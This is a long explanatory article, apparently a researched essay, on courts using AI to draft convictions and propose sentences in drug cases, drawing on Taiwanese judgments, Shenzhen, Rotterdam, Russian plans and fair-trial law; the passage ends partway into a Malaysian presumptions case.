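# AI-Drafted Convictions in Drug Cases: Fair Trial Rights, Consistent Sentences and the Judge's Responsibility

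## How a drug charge becomes a written judgment

An AI-drafted conviction is a judgment of guilt that a judge adopted after software wrote some or all of the text. Courts in several countries have tried or introduced software that proposes sentences or drafts judgments in criminal cases. A draft judgment sets out the court's proposed findings, reasons and outcome, and it has no legal force until a judge adopts it. Courts use this software for drug offences because they handle so many of them and because the penalty often depends on the type and weight of the drug. The disputes are over whether the accused still gets a fair trial, whether similar cases end in similar sentences, and who finds and answers for the mistakes.

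Those disputes are hard to follow without knowing what goes into a judgment and who writes it when no AI is involved. Taiwan's courts publish even very short drug judgments, some with the prosecutor's document attached, so a reader can trace a case almost line by line.

### From the seizure to the signature

Late in the evening of 4 March 2024, police in Taichung, a city in central Taiwan, arrested a man at home on a warrant from another case and found two small bags of crystals. He admitted buying them the previous October from someone he knew online, for 1,000 New Taiwan dollars (NT$) each. The bags weighed 0.27 and 0.35 grams with packaging. A hospital laboratory identified the contents as methamphetamine, with net weights of 0.0686 and 0.0802 grams. On 12 February 2025 the prosecutor asked for a conviction. On 18 March a judge, deciding from the written file, imposed 40 days' detention,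 a short jail term that the man could exchange for a fine of NT$1,000 a day. The Taichung District Court's *臺灣臺中地方法院刑事簡易判決 114年度中簡字第507號* (2025) records these facts. In it, the judge adopted all of the prosecutor's facts and evidence, including a stray character in the purchase date.

Before any laboratory analysis, police often run a field test, a quick chemical test that is less reliable. The Taichung documents mention no field test, but British rules show when one can be used as evidence. Under the Home Office's *Circular 015/2012* (2012), police may use an approved kit as evidence mainly where the person admits having the drug, agrees what it is, and holds a small amount for personal use. Even then, the result should not be the only evidence for the charge, since some kits also react to common legal materials. If the person disputes the result or withdraws the admission, the sample has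 to go to a laboratory. The Forensic Capability Network's *Streamlined Forensic Reporting (SFR)*, a standard police form for reporting these results, says that to start a dispute, the accused alerts the defence lawyer, pleads not guilty at the first hearing and informs the court. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Regulator's notification 02-2025* (2025) warns that street drugs are now often mixtures and that kits can miss or misidentify what is in them.

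A confirmatory test is a laboratory analysis that identifies the substance and can serve as proof at trial. It can also establish weight and purity. Some cases involve two confirmatory tests. In the Taichung District Court's *臺灣臺中地方法院刑事簡易判決 114年度簡字第148號*, the court sent the urine sample to another laboratory at the prosecutor's request before convicting the defendant on a guilty plea.

Once the results are back, the prosecutor decides what to charge and which procedure to use. Minor cases can go through a summary procedure, a shortened criminal process with little or no hearing of evidence. Taiwan has two versions. In a judgment on the papers, the judge decides from the case file and need not summon the accused, who can request a hearing in writing. A simplified trial includes a hearing, but once the accused has pleaded guilty, the judge can set aside the usual rules on out-of-court statements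 and on questioning witnesses. The Taiwanese law firm Lee and Li says the reason for summary procedure is to save resources, and that it also resolves minor cases quickly.

A court can convict on the papers without a guilty plea. In the Taichung District Court's *臺灣臺中地方法院刑事簡易判決 114年度中簡字第220號*, the accused denied using drugs. The judge convicted anyway and imposed a six-month sentence. The judgment adopted by reference the prosecutor's reasons for rejecting the denial, so the prosecutor had written the court's answer to the defence.

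### What the prosecution must prove

To convict someone of possession, a court needs proof that the substance is a controlled drug, that the accused had it or controlled it, and that the accused knew about it. According to *Drug Offences*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, a drug in someone else's custody can still be in the accused's possession if he controls it. He must have known about the item, but not necessarily that it was a controlled drug. The accused has a defence if he did not believe, suspect or have reason to suspect that it was one. He only has to point to some evidence for this, and the prosecution must then disprove it.

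For possession with intent to supply, the prosecution must also prove that the defendant intended to pass the drug on. Few people admit this, so prosecutors usually ask the court to infer it from a combination of signs, such as more of the drug than one person would use, small wrapped portions, scales and customer lists. Cash alone does not prove an intention to supply in future, since it may come from past sales.

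Whether the accused intended to sell the drug can greatly affect both the sentence and the type of trial. Taiwan's Narcotics Hazard Prevention Act, in the Ministry of Justice's English text, sorts drugs into four categories, with heroin and cocaine in Category 1 and cannabis and amphetamines in Category 2. Simple possession of a small amount of a Category 2 drug carries at most two years in prison, while possession of the same amount with intent to sell carries at least five. Intent to sell also rules out a simplified trial, which is unavailable for offences with a minimum sentence of three years or more.

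### How weight changes the offence

A threshold quantity is a weight of drug at which the law changes the offence, the penalty range or the burden of proof. In Taiwan, the thresholds for possession are based on the weight of the pure drug, excluding anything mixed into it. A court can add a fine to the prison terms in the last column.

| Category and example | Threshold (pure weight) | Possession below the threshold | Possession at or above it |
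|---|---|---|---|
| 1, heroin | 10 g | Up to 3 years' prison, detention or a fine | 1 to 7 years' prison |
| 2, methamphetamine | 20 g | Up to 2 years' prison, detention or a fine | 6 months to 5 years' prison |
| 3, ketamine | 5 g | Fine of NT$10,000 to 50,000 and a class on drug harms | Up to 2 years' prison |
| 4, alprazolam | 5 g | Fine of NT$10,000 to 50,000 and a class on drug harms | Up to 1 year's prison |

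If police seize 30 grams of powder that is 70% methamphetamine, it holds 21 grams of the drug and the court must impose at least six months in prison. At 65% purity it holds 19.5 grams, and a fine becomes possible. In a similarly close real case, the New Taipei District Court's *臺灣新北地方法院刑事判決 113年度審易字第2262號* (2024), four bags contained 21.1722 grams of pure methamphetamine and the accused received ten months. If the measured purity had been 5.6% lower, the total would have fallen below 20 grams and the offence would have been different. The Taoyuan District Court's *臺灣桃園地方法院刑事簡易判決 114年度壢簡字第204號* records 20 days' detention for a far smaller amount, a packet of cannabis of which 0.012 grams remained after testing.

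For Categories 3 and 4, the threshold separates a crime from an administrative fine, so a judgment that omits it omits part of the offence. In the Taichung District Court's *臺灣臺中地方法院刑事簡易判決 114年度中簡字第547號*, a ketamine case, the prosecutor's text said that nobody may possess the drug without permission. The judge corrected this to possession of 5 grams or more by pure weight. A reader could miss the error in the original sentence.

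Legislatures also change the weight thresholds. In 2017, the threshold for Category 3 and 4 drugs was 20 grams, and the justice minister wanted to lower it (Taipei Times, 2017). The minister also wanted to stop counting only the pure drug for Categories 1 and 2. The threshold is now 5 grams, but the law still counts only the pure drug. Software trained on judgments under the old law would have learned the outdated 20-gram threshold.

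### The parts of a judgment

Taiwan's judges deliberate in private and do not discuss their cases afterwards, so convicted people can find out why they lost mainly from the written reasons. The Taichung District Court's *臺灣臺中地方法院刑事判決 114年度易字第421號* (2025), dated 27 February 2025, is short enough to examine part by part. The accused had pleaded guilty to using a Category 2 drug, and the judge held a simplified trial.

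The judgment opens by stating that the defendant is guilty of using the drug, as a repeat offender, and is sentenced to seven months in prison. The authorities carry out this order, and an appeal court can uphold or overturn it.

The facts come next. A guilty judgment must state them, unlike an acquittal, because a finding of guilt has such a large effect on the accused, as 楊 (2024) explains for lay readers in *怎麼看懂判決書*. The facts also set the limits of the case. A court may not convict someone of a crime that the prosecutor did not charge, and the charge must be specific enough for the accused to prepare a defence, according to a ruling excerpted by the law professor 蘇 (2026) in *刑事訴訟法類*. Appeal judges can check whether the stated facts cover each element of the offence. In the Taichung case, the judge wrote almost no facts and instead adopted the indictment by reference, correcting the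 time and place of the drug use.

The judgment brings in the evidence by the same reference and adds the accused's confession in court. A list of evidence shows the accused which documents to challenge. It also gives an appeal court something to compare the facts with. Conventus Law (2020) reported a Taiwanese decision that a guilty judgment is unlawful unless its facts and reasons agree with each other and with the evidence. Shortened judgments offer less to compare. Lee and Li explain that since 2004 a judgment on the papers has only had to name the evidence, without describing its content. The law firm TIPLO (2004) reported a similar cut for sentences under six months, but judges must still say why they rejected evidence in the accused's favour. It seems right to have kept that requirement, since it is the part an innocent person would need most.

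Then the judge classifies the offence. Using a Category 2 drug falls under Article 10 of the Act, which sets a maximum sentence of three years. The judge treated the brief possession before use as part of the use, so the accused was not convicted separately of possession. The accused learns from the classification which penalties the court could impose, and an appeal court can review the classification as a question of law.

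Most of the judge's own writing gives the reasons for the sentence. The accused had used drugs again after a treatment order and an earlier conviction, which the judge took as a sign of weak self-control that called for punishment. The judge counted in his favour that he had harmed only himself and had confessed in court after first denying the offence to police. The judge also noted his schooling, his work as a plumber and electrician, his income and his lack of dependants. These reasons let the accused see which parts of his life counted for or against him, and an appeal court can check them for a factor that the judge got wrong or left out. A notice at the end gives him 20 days to file an appeal with specific reasons.

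Some of this wording had already appeared in the Taichung District Court's *臺灣臺中地方法院刑事簡易判決 114年度簡字第382號* (2025), which the same judge signed one day earlier in the case of another repeat offender. The paragraph justifying a heavier sentence for reoffending is identical in both judgments, including a missing character. It may well have been right both times, since both people had earlier convictions for drug use. Still, it finds that the individual responds weakly to punishment and that the increase will not exceed what he deserves. The court was using stock text for these individual findings without any sign of AI.

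### Three kinds of software

A form-filling template is the simplest tool now available. It has fixed wording, approved beforehand, with blanks for the date, the drug, the weight and the certificate number. The British police form for field tests works this way, and so, in effect, does the paragraph on repeat offenders. Errors occur when a blank contains a false entry or a standard paragraph is used in a case it does not fit.

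A sentencing recommendation tool proposes a penalty based on the features of a case, usually by comparing it with past cases. *Using AI to Predict Trafficking Sentences* (HKU Bulletin, 2021) describes a University of Hong Kong predictor that takes the drug's type and weight, the plea, and the aggravating and mitigating factors, and returns a prison term. Such a tool does not find facts, so someone must decide what the accused did before entering the details.

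A language model is software trained on large amounts of text that writes new text by predicting what is likely to come next. It could write the whole Taichung judgment from the indictment and the laboratory certificates, including the remarks on the man's self-control. Nobody has approved those sentences in advance, and a likely sentence can be false. For example, confessions are common in drug judgments, so a model could plausibly write one into a case where the accused denied everything. A court can also combine tools, such as by having a language model write the reasons for a penalty that a sentencing tool proposed.

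### Routine cases and the others

Developers start with drug cases because there are many past judgments to learn from and because penalties tied to weight give the software a clear pattern. The Hong Kong team gave both reasons for its choice. Guilty pleas also help because they leave few facts in dispute, and the remaining details often fit into a few fields.

The saving may be smaller than it looks, though. In both the two-bag case and the February 2025 case, the judge covered the facts and evidence in a single sentence by adopting the prosecutor's text. The rest of the judgment was mostly the reasons for the penalty, the part that depends most on the individual defendant.

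Many drug cases are also less routine than they look on paper. A courier may believe that a parcel holds something legal. The laboratory certificate and the weight would be the same as in a smuggler's case, so the verdict would depend on messages, packaging and whether the courier's account is credible. If drugs are found in a shared flat, the court has to decide whose they were. Under English law, an occupier who knowingly permits others to supply drugs there can also be convicted. The Crown Prosecution Service advises that deliberately looking away may be enough, but merely suspecting is not.

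How the police got the evidence can matter as much as what they found. The New Taipei file includes a signed consent to the search. If the accused disputed that consent, the judge would have to decide whether the search was lawful and, if it was not, weigh the accused's rights against the public interest before admitting the drugs. Entrapment also requires a judgement of degree. *刑事訴訟法類* (蘇) discusses a June 2025 ruling in which Taiwan's Supreme Court held that an undercover operation is unlawful if it puts excessive pressure on someone to commit the crime. The court considers how often the police repeated the inducement, how long they kept it up and how much profit they offered. An indictment prepared by the police and prosecutor may contain little of this information.

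Dependence complicates even the simplest charge. Taiwan's Act sends a person who uses Category 1 or 2 drugs to a centre for up to two months of observation and treatment, and the prosecutor drops the case if the centre finds no tendency to continue. Someone who uses again within three years of release goes to court instead. The accused who denied the offence had been released on 4 November 2021, so the prosecution depended on whether the new use fell within three years of that date. A court can treat relapse as weak self-control and count it against the accused, as the February 2025 judgment did, although relapse is also to be expected in someone who is dependent. A model trained on such judgments would probably learn to attribute relapse to weak self-control.

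## Where drafting ends and deciding begins

A language model is drafting when a judge concludes that a man who relapsed has weak self-control and asks the model to put that into words. If the judge instead asks for reasons for a seven-month term and the model produces the remark about self-control, it has decided something about the man that the judge had not, even though the wording of the judgment could be the same.

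Drafting means putting a decision already made into words, while deciding means settling the facts, the guilt or the penalty. Courts that use this software nearly always call it a drafting aid. One way to check is to list everything the judge had decided before the software produced the text, then ask whether two drafts could both fit that list but differ on a fact, the offence or the sentence. If they could, the software settled that point, and the result will stand unless the judge notices and changes it.

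In the case of the Taichung man with two small bags of methamphetamine, the judge might have entered only that the man was guilty of possession and had confessed. A draft imposing either 40 days' detention or six months in prison would fit those entries, and the law allows both, so the software would be proposing the penalty. If the judge had also entered the 40 days, the software would still be supplying the reasons, because the draft could stress how little the man had or how readily he confessed. An appeal court would later read those reasons as the judge's own.

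### Rotterdam and the reasons for a sentence

The District Court in Rotterdam, in the Netherlands, settled nearly everything before it tried AI on a criminal judgment, and used it only for the passage explaining how the court arrived at the sentence. According to Advocatie, a Dutch trade publication for lawyers, the AI helped to structure and word that passage but was not used to make any decision or weigh the considerations. Criminal judges and a court lawyer reviewed its suggestions and changed them where necessary. Nobody entered privacy-sensitive information. The judges liked the speed and clear structure, but they thought public AI tools were of limited use, partly because of data protection, and were considering a closed internal system.

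On this account, the verdict and the sentence were both settled, so the AI was used almost purely for drafting. Only the structure was still open. In a passage on sentencing, structure largely means the order of the considerations and the space each one gets. The published account leaves out the offence and the AI's suggestions, so an outsider cannot tell how much the judges changed.

The privacy rule would also be awkward in a drug case, where the reasons may depend on the accused's treatment history, work and income. If the court withholds these details from the software, it gets back a general passage and has to add the personal reasons, which are most of what the accused needs to read.

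Dutch judges have since received a closed AI system, but for other work. Hogeschool Leiden's *GAI als onderzoekstool binnen de Rechtspraak* (2026) describes RechtspraakGPT, an assistant the judiciary released to its staff on 10 December 2025. It runs on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, and has no connection to the web. Staff may use it to structure, summarise or rewrite texts outside the "primary process", which is the handling of cases. The Council for the Judiciary forbids judges and clerks from using commercial tools such as ChatGPT. Writing sentencing reasons is part of handling a case, so the use Rotterdam tried seems to fall outside the new assistant's purpose.

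### Shenzhen's three steps

Courts in Shenzhen, in southern China, have gone much further, using an AI system in more than 600,000 cases since 28 June 2024, according to *AI参与深圳超60万件案件审理，司法公正如何保障？* (2026) by the business news outlet 第一财经. Most of the detail about the system comes from Liu Zhuang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong who interviewed about twenty judges and developers in the months after the launch. The city's Intermediate Court developed the system with a technology company and assigned 11 judges to the project full time. The developers took an existing Chinese language model and trained it further on statutes, published judgments and legal scholarship.

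The software reads the parties' claims and evidence, summarises the facts and lists the points in dispute. It then suggests questions for the judge to ask at the hearing, a feature the court considers most useful for less experienced judges. Once the judge has reached a preliminary decision, the software writes the reasons for it, and the judge revises them and completes the judgment. In 2026 the courts added an agent (software that plans its own steps) that answers judges' questions from the case file.

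Liu Zhuang describes a stable pattern in which the judge decides, the model writes the reasons and the judge revises them, so the AI makes no substantive judgment. That seems a fair description of how the reasons are written. But the software produces the summary of the facts and the list of disputed points before the judge has decided anything. In a case about drugs in a shared flat, the list might include the weight of the drugs but leave out whether the accused knew they were there. The judge can still read the whole file and raise the point, but a busy judge who trusts the list may not. The software would then have settled part of the case before any of the judgment was written.

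Liu Zhuang expects the pattern to last at least ten years because AI cannot yet judge facts and because Chinese rules make the judge responsible for the decision however good the technology becomes. The first reason looks weaker, since the system already summarises facts and its agent now answers questions about them.

The system began with civil and commercial disputes, and 第一财经 mentions only briefly that judges can now use it in criminal and administrative cases too. The inputs described in the article, a claimant's complaint and a defendant's answer, belong to civil procedure. The article does not break down the 600,000 cases by type or say whether a judge in a criminal case must decide the length of the prison term before the model starts drafting. That last detail is probably the most important one for a drug case, because if "guilty" is enough for a preliminary decision, the model could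 propose the sentence and also write the reasons for it.

Some judges who hear small-loan cases had little interest in the system because those cases need hardly any reasoning. A senior judge in company cases valued it because it did not miss details in a long file, although others doubted that it could handle the hardest cases. Routine drug possession cases look more like the small-loan cases because their judgments are already so short. The software seems to have more to offer in a contested case with a long file, but a summary is also most likely to leave out something important in such a case.

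China's Supreme People's Court has built the system's functions into its national case platform. The plan is to extend them across the country after a trial in 23 courts.

### Taiwan's drafting program

Taiwan's program would have let the judge decide the verdict but left more of the other decisions open. The Judicial Yuan, which runs the island's courts, developed it with the phone company Chunghwa Telecom. An anonymous source described it to the Taipei Times in 2023. Judges in criminal courts were handling 59.67 cases a month, up from 56.1 in 2013, and a quarter of the cases were for drink-driving. The program was meant for drink-driving and assisting fraud, which the source called single-offence cases, and not for drug offences.

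The judge would make a few selections and ask for a draft. The table sets these against what the software would write.

| Part of the judgment | What the judge selects | What the software supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | Guilty or not guilty | The wording |
| Facts | Confessed or denied; whether the evidence shows that a crime took place | The account of what happened |
| Law | The laws that apply | The citations, including procedural law |
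| Sentence | No selection reported | A penalty gauged from past rulings |
| Reasons | Nothing beyond the selections above | The full text |

A judge who was satisfied could enter the draft as the ruling straight away.

Under the definition used here, the software is drafting in the verdict row but deciding in the sentence row, because two drafts could match every selection the judge made and still contain different penalties. The source may have described the system loosely, and a later version might have asked the judge for the sentence. As described, though, the judge would first see a penalty when the software proposed one.

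It is also unclear how the program would have gauged a sentence from past rulings. It was a language model, mT5, trained on rulings from 1996 to 2021, rather than a tool for recommending sentences. Such a model can produce a number simply because that number often follows similar text. This might make little difference in an ordinary drink-driving case, but in a drug case the number could be wrong because it reflects rulings that predate the current weight thresholds.

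The Judicial Yuan announced the program on 27 August 2023 and promised in the headline that judges would still decide the core of each case. A month later the Judicial Reform Foundation, a campaign group, raised three questions and three risks at a press conference. The Judicial Yuan replied the next day. On 6 October it announced that it was still writing guidelines and considering when to launch. *The Limits of Generative AI in the Drafting of Judicial Documents* (Liu, 2026), a master's thesis from Taiwan, lists these statements and reports that the Judicial Yuan had put the program on hold by 2026. It is unclear whether any judge used the program on a real case before then.

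The Judicial Yuan has since written guidelines that describe AI as an aid for finding material, summarising it and improving workflow, according to the news agency report *正確使用AI 司法機關推模型指引規範* (蘇, 2026). They require judges to weigh the evidence, find the facts, apply the law and set the sentence themselves. Using a program to gauge the sentence would not fit the guidelines, and using one to write the account of the facts might not either.

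Liu's thesis proposes a stricter arrangement, modelled on a traffic light. Red bans AI from fact-finding, applying the law and forming the judge's inner conviction. Yellow allows limited use if a person reviews the output, the court can trace its source and nobody enters non-public material. Green allows AI to draft routine documents for enforcing judgments if a person gives final confirmation. This would be simple to apply, but it sorts text by subject. A paragraph of law that a judge dictated and a model tidied up would be red, even though the judge had decided everything in it. Asking what the judge had already decided seems to address the actual worry more directly, but it is harder to police because nobody outside the judge's office can see whether the decision or the draft came first.

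### Vologda and the Russian plans

The best-known Russian example is the Vologda Regional Court, north of Moscow. Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Russia* (2026) cites a report that the court uses AI to draft judicial decisions. The paper does not specify the offences, so it is unclear whether drug cases were among them.

The same survey also describes a more modest use of AI in Vologda and the Komi Republic, where it helps judges find the relevant rules, analyse and compare documents, and explain possible reasons for upholding or overturning a decision. The last task sounds like appeal work. If judges ask for reasons on both sides before deciding, the software is helping with the decision itself, even if they write every word afterwards.

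Officials describe a more limited use of AI. Igor Krasnov, who chairs Russia's Supreme Court, named Vologda in October 2026 among more than 20 regions testing AI. *Проработка моделей ИИ идет в судах уже более 20 регионов РФ* (Верпета, 2026) reports that Krasnov called AI technical help for the judge and spoke of using it to spot contradictions in documents, record hearings and analyse case law. *Верховный суд утвердил концепцию внедрения ИИ в судопроизводство* (Мурза, 2026) reports that the ten regions in the first round, including Vologda, transcribed more than 6,900 hours of audio. Until someone publishes one of the drafts, it would be unwise to treat Vologda as a court where AI writes convictions.

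The national plan is more definite. Krasnov approved it on 3 September 2026, according to Некрасова's *Правосудие в один клик* (2026). Under the plan, AI is to reach every stage of a judge's work by 2030. According to the headline of CNews's *Через три года готовить судебные акты в российских судах будет ИИ* (2026), AI will be preparing judicial acts within about three years. Москва 24's *Более 95% судей в России будут использовать ИИ к 2030 году* (2026) repeats a newspaper estimate that neural networks could produce between 30% and 50% of draft procedural documents. *Логика судебного акта и галлюцинации ИИ* (2026), a summary of a Supreme Court judge's priorities by the legal news agency РАПСИ, says that AI could help draft the final decision and will not hallucinate, or invent things, although the Supreme Court's own list of risks includes hallucinations.

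Under the plan, a human judge still decides each case but may have little time to do so. Russian justices of the peace, who hear minor cases, each handle an average of 490 a month, according to Мурза. If they did nothing else for 21 eight-hour working days, they would have about 20 minutes per case. Krasnov has complained that some regions practise assembly-line justice, putting deadlines and targets ahead of the substance of cases. A judge working under these conditions may not have decided much before opening a draft.

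### The search for machine-written drug judgments

No court seems to have published an account of software that writes its drug judgments, but some systems come close. Judges in Moscow and elsewhere in Russia have used AI for sentencing templates for standard offences, and the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice gives traffic crimes and theft as examples. Since 2024, Moscow's justices of the peace have also had a system that drafts documents in administrative cases. Russian law treats possession of very small amounts of a drug as an administrative offence, punishable by a fine or up to 15 days' detention. The system could therefore already be drafting drug decisions, although they would not be criminal convictions.

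*JudgeGPT* (Ferrari, Narang and Chien, 2025) describes China's Same Type Case Reference system, which finds and analyses similar past cases and drafts judgments. Drug cases would suit it for the reasons that attracted the Hong Kong developers, but the paper's description does not tie it to any offence. Malaysian courts have used software to recommend sentences for drug possession.

In Kazakhstan, one AI tool drafts rulings in routine or uncontested matters, mostly civil, for a judge to review. Another reportedly suggests the "optimal" punishment in criminal cases, according to the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Kazakhstan* (2026). Prosecutors' appeals against sentences reportedly fell by 20% between 2020 and 2024, while the second tool was in use. Sentences may have become more accurate or moved closer to what prosecutors ask for. Data on appeals by the accused would help distinguish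 these explanations. If a court combined the two tools, the judge would receive a suggested penalty and draft reasons for it without having decided either.

Machine-written text can also enter a judgment through documents drafted before the case reaches court. Investigators in Kazakhstan have an AI assistant that drafts their documents, including the final ones in a case, for an investigator to check and sign. Taiwan's Ministry of Justice began a project in June 2026 to build its own language model for legal work. If prosecutors ever use such a model to write charges, judges who adopt the charges by reference, as those in Taichung did, would be adopting the model's account of the facts, and rules on judges' use of AI would not cover this.

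### Conviction without a judge

England and Wales have legislated for a procedure that convicts and sentences people without a judge. Under the Judicial Review and Courts Act 2022, an adult accused of certain minor offences could plead guilty online and agree to an automatic conviction. The system would record the conviction and impose a fine set in advance. A magistrates' court could cancel the conviction afterwards if it was unjust.

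The offence must be one that only a magistrates' court can try, it must not carry a prison sentence, and ministers must have listed it in regulations. The government planned to start with travelling on a train or tram without a ticket and rod fishing without a licence. Drug possession does not meet the first two conditions. It can go to the Crown Court, which tries serious cases with a jury, and the maximum sentence there is seven years for Class A drugs such as heroin, five for Class B drugs such as cannabis and two for Class C. Ministers could not add it by regulation, so Parliament would have to change the law. The Act also left the starting date to ministers, who do not appear to have set one.

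This software would decide less than Taiwan's, because Parliament and ministers have chosen the penalty, the accused supplies the admission, and only one result can follow. The danger is that nobody checks the admission. A passenger accused over a train ticket usually knows whether the admission is right, but someone accused of a drug offence may not. A man can admit to buying a bag of crystals without knowing what is in it, and he cannot know its pure weight, because only a laboratory can establish those facts.

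### How a draft can settle a case

There are good arguments for giving judges a controlled drafting tool to use once they have fixed the verdict and the sentence. Courts already rely on stock paragraphs and on text from prosecutors and clerks, and a clear draft may be easier for the accused to understand. Liu Zhuang adds that many judges, in China and elsewhere, already use commercial chatbots privately, and that an official system is safer because private use risks leaks and invented content. These arguments are weaker support for the claim that the text has no influence on the result.

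In an invented case under Taiwanese law, police find 6 grams of methamphetamine in twelve small bags at a man's flat, along with a scale and NT$40,000 in cash. He tells them that he buys in bulk to save money and weighs his doses. His employer paid him NT$40,000 the day before, and his phone contains no messages to buyers. One draft begins with the twelve bags, the scale and the cash, and ends with the accused's claim that the drugs were for his own use. Another begins with his wages and the search of his phone, then gives the weight of the drug and his explanation for the scale.

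Every statement in both drafts is true, so a clerk checking for false statements would pass them both. But the first reads like possession with intent to supply, and the second like simple possession, which carries much lighter penalties. If the judge has already decided what the man intended, the order of the facts only affects how the judgment reads. But when a draft arrives before the judge has decided this, as Shenzhen's summaries do, it could well determine the outcome.

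Beekhof and de Kluiver (2026), in *AI en rechtspraak*, ask what is at stake in principle when AI steers how a case is understood. They write about Dutch civil justice, where each side presents its own version of the dispute. The problem may be worse in criminal cases. Police and prosecutors compile most of the file, so a faithful summary will tend to follow their version. The man's explanation might take up three lines of an interview record, while the scale appears in the search report, the photographs and the charge. Software that allots space by how often something appears would count the scale three times.

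A proposed penalty is different because it may contain no error to correct. For the man with the two bags, 40 days' detention was lawful and 50 would have been too, so a judge could check a draft proposing 50 and find no mistake. People who see a number first also tend to settle near it, which psychologists call anchoring. How far this happens to judges using AI is a question for experiments. Even a weak effect could matter, since a judge who would have chosen 40 days has no particular reason to reject 50. Judges could avoid this by choosing the sentence before opening the draft, which would take very little time in a routine case.

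Writing out the reasons for a decision can also reveal problems with it. American judges sometimes say an opinion "won't write" when they try to explain a conclusion that seemed sound and find that they can't. The prosecution of the Taichung man who denied using drugs depended on how soon the alleged new use followed his release from treatment. To explain in writing why the denial fails, a judge has to compare the date of release with the date of use and name the evidence for each, and would probably notice any doubt about either date. The judge could more easily miss that doubt when reading a finished paragraph that gives both dates and states the conclusion confidently.

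Liu Zhuang and other researchers call a related worry the echo of bias. In Shenzhen, the model receives the judge's preliminary decision and writes an orderly argument for it from selected information. If the decision was wrong, the argument may make it look right, and the judge loses the chance to find the mistake while writing the argument. On this view, a better model makes the problem worse because its arguments are more convincing. Liu Zhuang stresses that there is not yet enough evidence for this and expects large benefits and small risks overall. The problem can arise even when the software invents nothing and agrees with the judge, so a court could not find it by checking the draft against the file.

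A human clerk may also write whatever the judge wants, but a clerk who has read the file can report that the reasons are unsound. A language model could do this too, if the court asked it to. Ferrari and colleagues include finding weaknesses in legal arguments among the uses of generative AI. In a contested drug case, a court could ask for the best draft acquittal alongside the conviction, or for a list of the facts that do not fit the verdict. Reading this second text would take the judge some of the time that the software was supposed to save.

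## The right of the accused to a fair hearing

Reading a draft acquittal alongside the draft conviction would take a judge's time, but it would serve rights that the accused already has. Article 14 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, and Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights set out most of these rights, including the rights to an independent and impartial court, to be presumed innocent and to have a proper chance to present a defence. In the United States, the Constitution forbids the government to take away anyone's liberty without "due process of law", and judges have derived similar rules from that phrase. The treaties do not bind every country that has tried court software. China has signed the covenant but not ratified it, Malaysia has never joined it, and Russia left the European Convention in 2022.

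These guarantees mostly concern procedure. According to the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the covenant, Article 14 does not guarantee that courts will make no mistakes. The committee leaves the assessment of facts and evidence to national courts unless that assessment was clearly arbitrary or amounted to a manifest error or a denial of justice. A conviction that software helped to write could therefore breach the accused's rights if the court reached it unfairly, even if it was correct, and an incorrect conviction would not necessarily breach them.

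### An independent court

The committee holds that the right to a competent, independent and impartial court has no exceptions, and that a criminal conviction by any other body is incompatible with the covenant. Under this reading, software could not convict people by itself, but a judge could adopt an AI draft if the judge really decided the case. It is less clear whether England's plan for automatic online convictions would comply, since the accused agrees to the procedure and a magistrates' court can cancel the result.

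Independence also means that the government must not be able to control or direct the court, so it matters who builds and updates the software. Taiwan's Ministry of Justice, which oversees prosecutors, is building a legal language model. If judges drafted convictions with it, the ministry could change how judgments describe evidence without giving any judge an order. A private supplier could do the same by accident in a routine update. *An AI Playground for the Courts* (Ho and Martin, 2026) argues for a secure space, controlled by the judiciary, where judges can test the most advanced models. Courts could use it to detect such changes, though they would still depend on companies for the models.

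Impartiality requires that judges have no preconceptions about the case in front of them and that the court also look impartial to a reasonable observer. If a judge opens a finished draft conviction before hearing the accused, the judge may still have an open mind, but an observer who knew about the draft would have good reason to doubt it. Courts could easily avoid this by setting the software to withhold any draft until the hearing is over.

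### The presumption of innocence

Under the covenant, the prosecution must prove the charge beyond reasonable doubt, and the accused gets the benefit of any doubt. The UN Human Rights Committee says courts may never depart from this, even in an emergency. The European Court of Human Rights' *Article 6 (criminal limb) Presumption of innocence* (2025) lists what the presumption of innocence governs during a trial, including the burden of proof, legal presumptions and premature statements by the trial court. A conviction drafted before the hearing comes close to a premature statement of guilt, although the accused would probably never see it.

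A model's training data can also bias it towards conviction. Suppose 95 of every 100 drug judgments that a model learned from were convictions. If a clerk gives the model a file with almost nothing in it and asks for a judgment, it will most likely write a conviction, even though the correct judgment is an acquittal because the prosecution has proved nothing. The 95% figure reflects which cases prosecutors chose to bring and how many people pleaded guilty, so it is not evidence against the next defendant.

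The imbalance may be larger than verdict counts indicate, because prosecutors drop many weak cases, which never produce a judgment. In Taiwan, a guilty judgment must also state the facts, while an acquittal need not, so a model would have far more detailed accounts of guilt to imitate than of innocence.

Judges also see far more convictions than acquittals, and the presumption of innocence exists partly to keep them from assuming guilt. Current models can follow an instruction to apply it and can write a competent acquittal on request, so the mix of verdicts in the training data probably matters less than it did for older programs such as Taiwan's. But an instruction cannot supply evidence that the model never received. If the court uploads only the charge and the laboratory certificate, the model has no defence to describe. In the Taichung case, the accused denied using drugs, and the prosecutor's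 document already included an answer to that denial. A model working from the document would most likely have written better prose but repeated the same answer.

The same software could protect the accused if the court gave it a different task. Before any drafting, it could list each element of the offence with the supporting evidence and its page number. For a courier who says he thought the parcel was legal, the only evidence listed for knowledge might be that he was carrying it. A tired judge who could overlook that gap in a thick file would be more likely to notice it in a short list. Courts could also test a drafting tool before using it by removing the laboratory certificate from some old files and checking whether the software still writes convictions.

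### How Malaysia turned weight into guilt

A statutory presumption treats one fact as proved once another is shown, unless the accused rebuts it. Malaysia's drug law contained two presumptions that courts could apply one on top of the other, and people were sentenced to death as a result. In *Alma Nudo Atenza v Public Prosecutor* (2019), the Federal Court of Malaysia describes how this worked in two cases.

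Alma Nudo Atenza, from the Philippines, landed in Kuala Lumpur on 19 August 2014. Customs officers found 2,556.4 grams of methamphetamine hidden in the linings of nine new handbags in her luggage. She said that a friend's boyfriend had hired her to carry diamonds and that another man had checked in the bag for her. The trial judge did not believe that anyone would send valuable diamonds in an unlocked bag. Orathai Prommatat, from Thailand, reported her suitcase missing after a flight from Bahrain. When it turned up, customs officers followed the delivery to her hotel, had her cut open the lining and found 693.4 grams of cocaine. She said she knew nothing about the drugs.

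The prosecution could use two presumptions in each case.

| Section of the Dangerous Drugs Act | What the prosecution had to show | What the court then presumed |
|---|---|---|
| 37(d) | The accused had custody or control of something containing the drug | She possessed the drug and knew what it was |
| 37(da) | The accused possessed at least 50 g of methamphetamine or 40 g of cocaine | She was trafficking |

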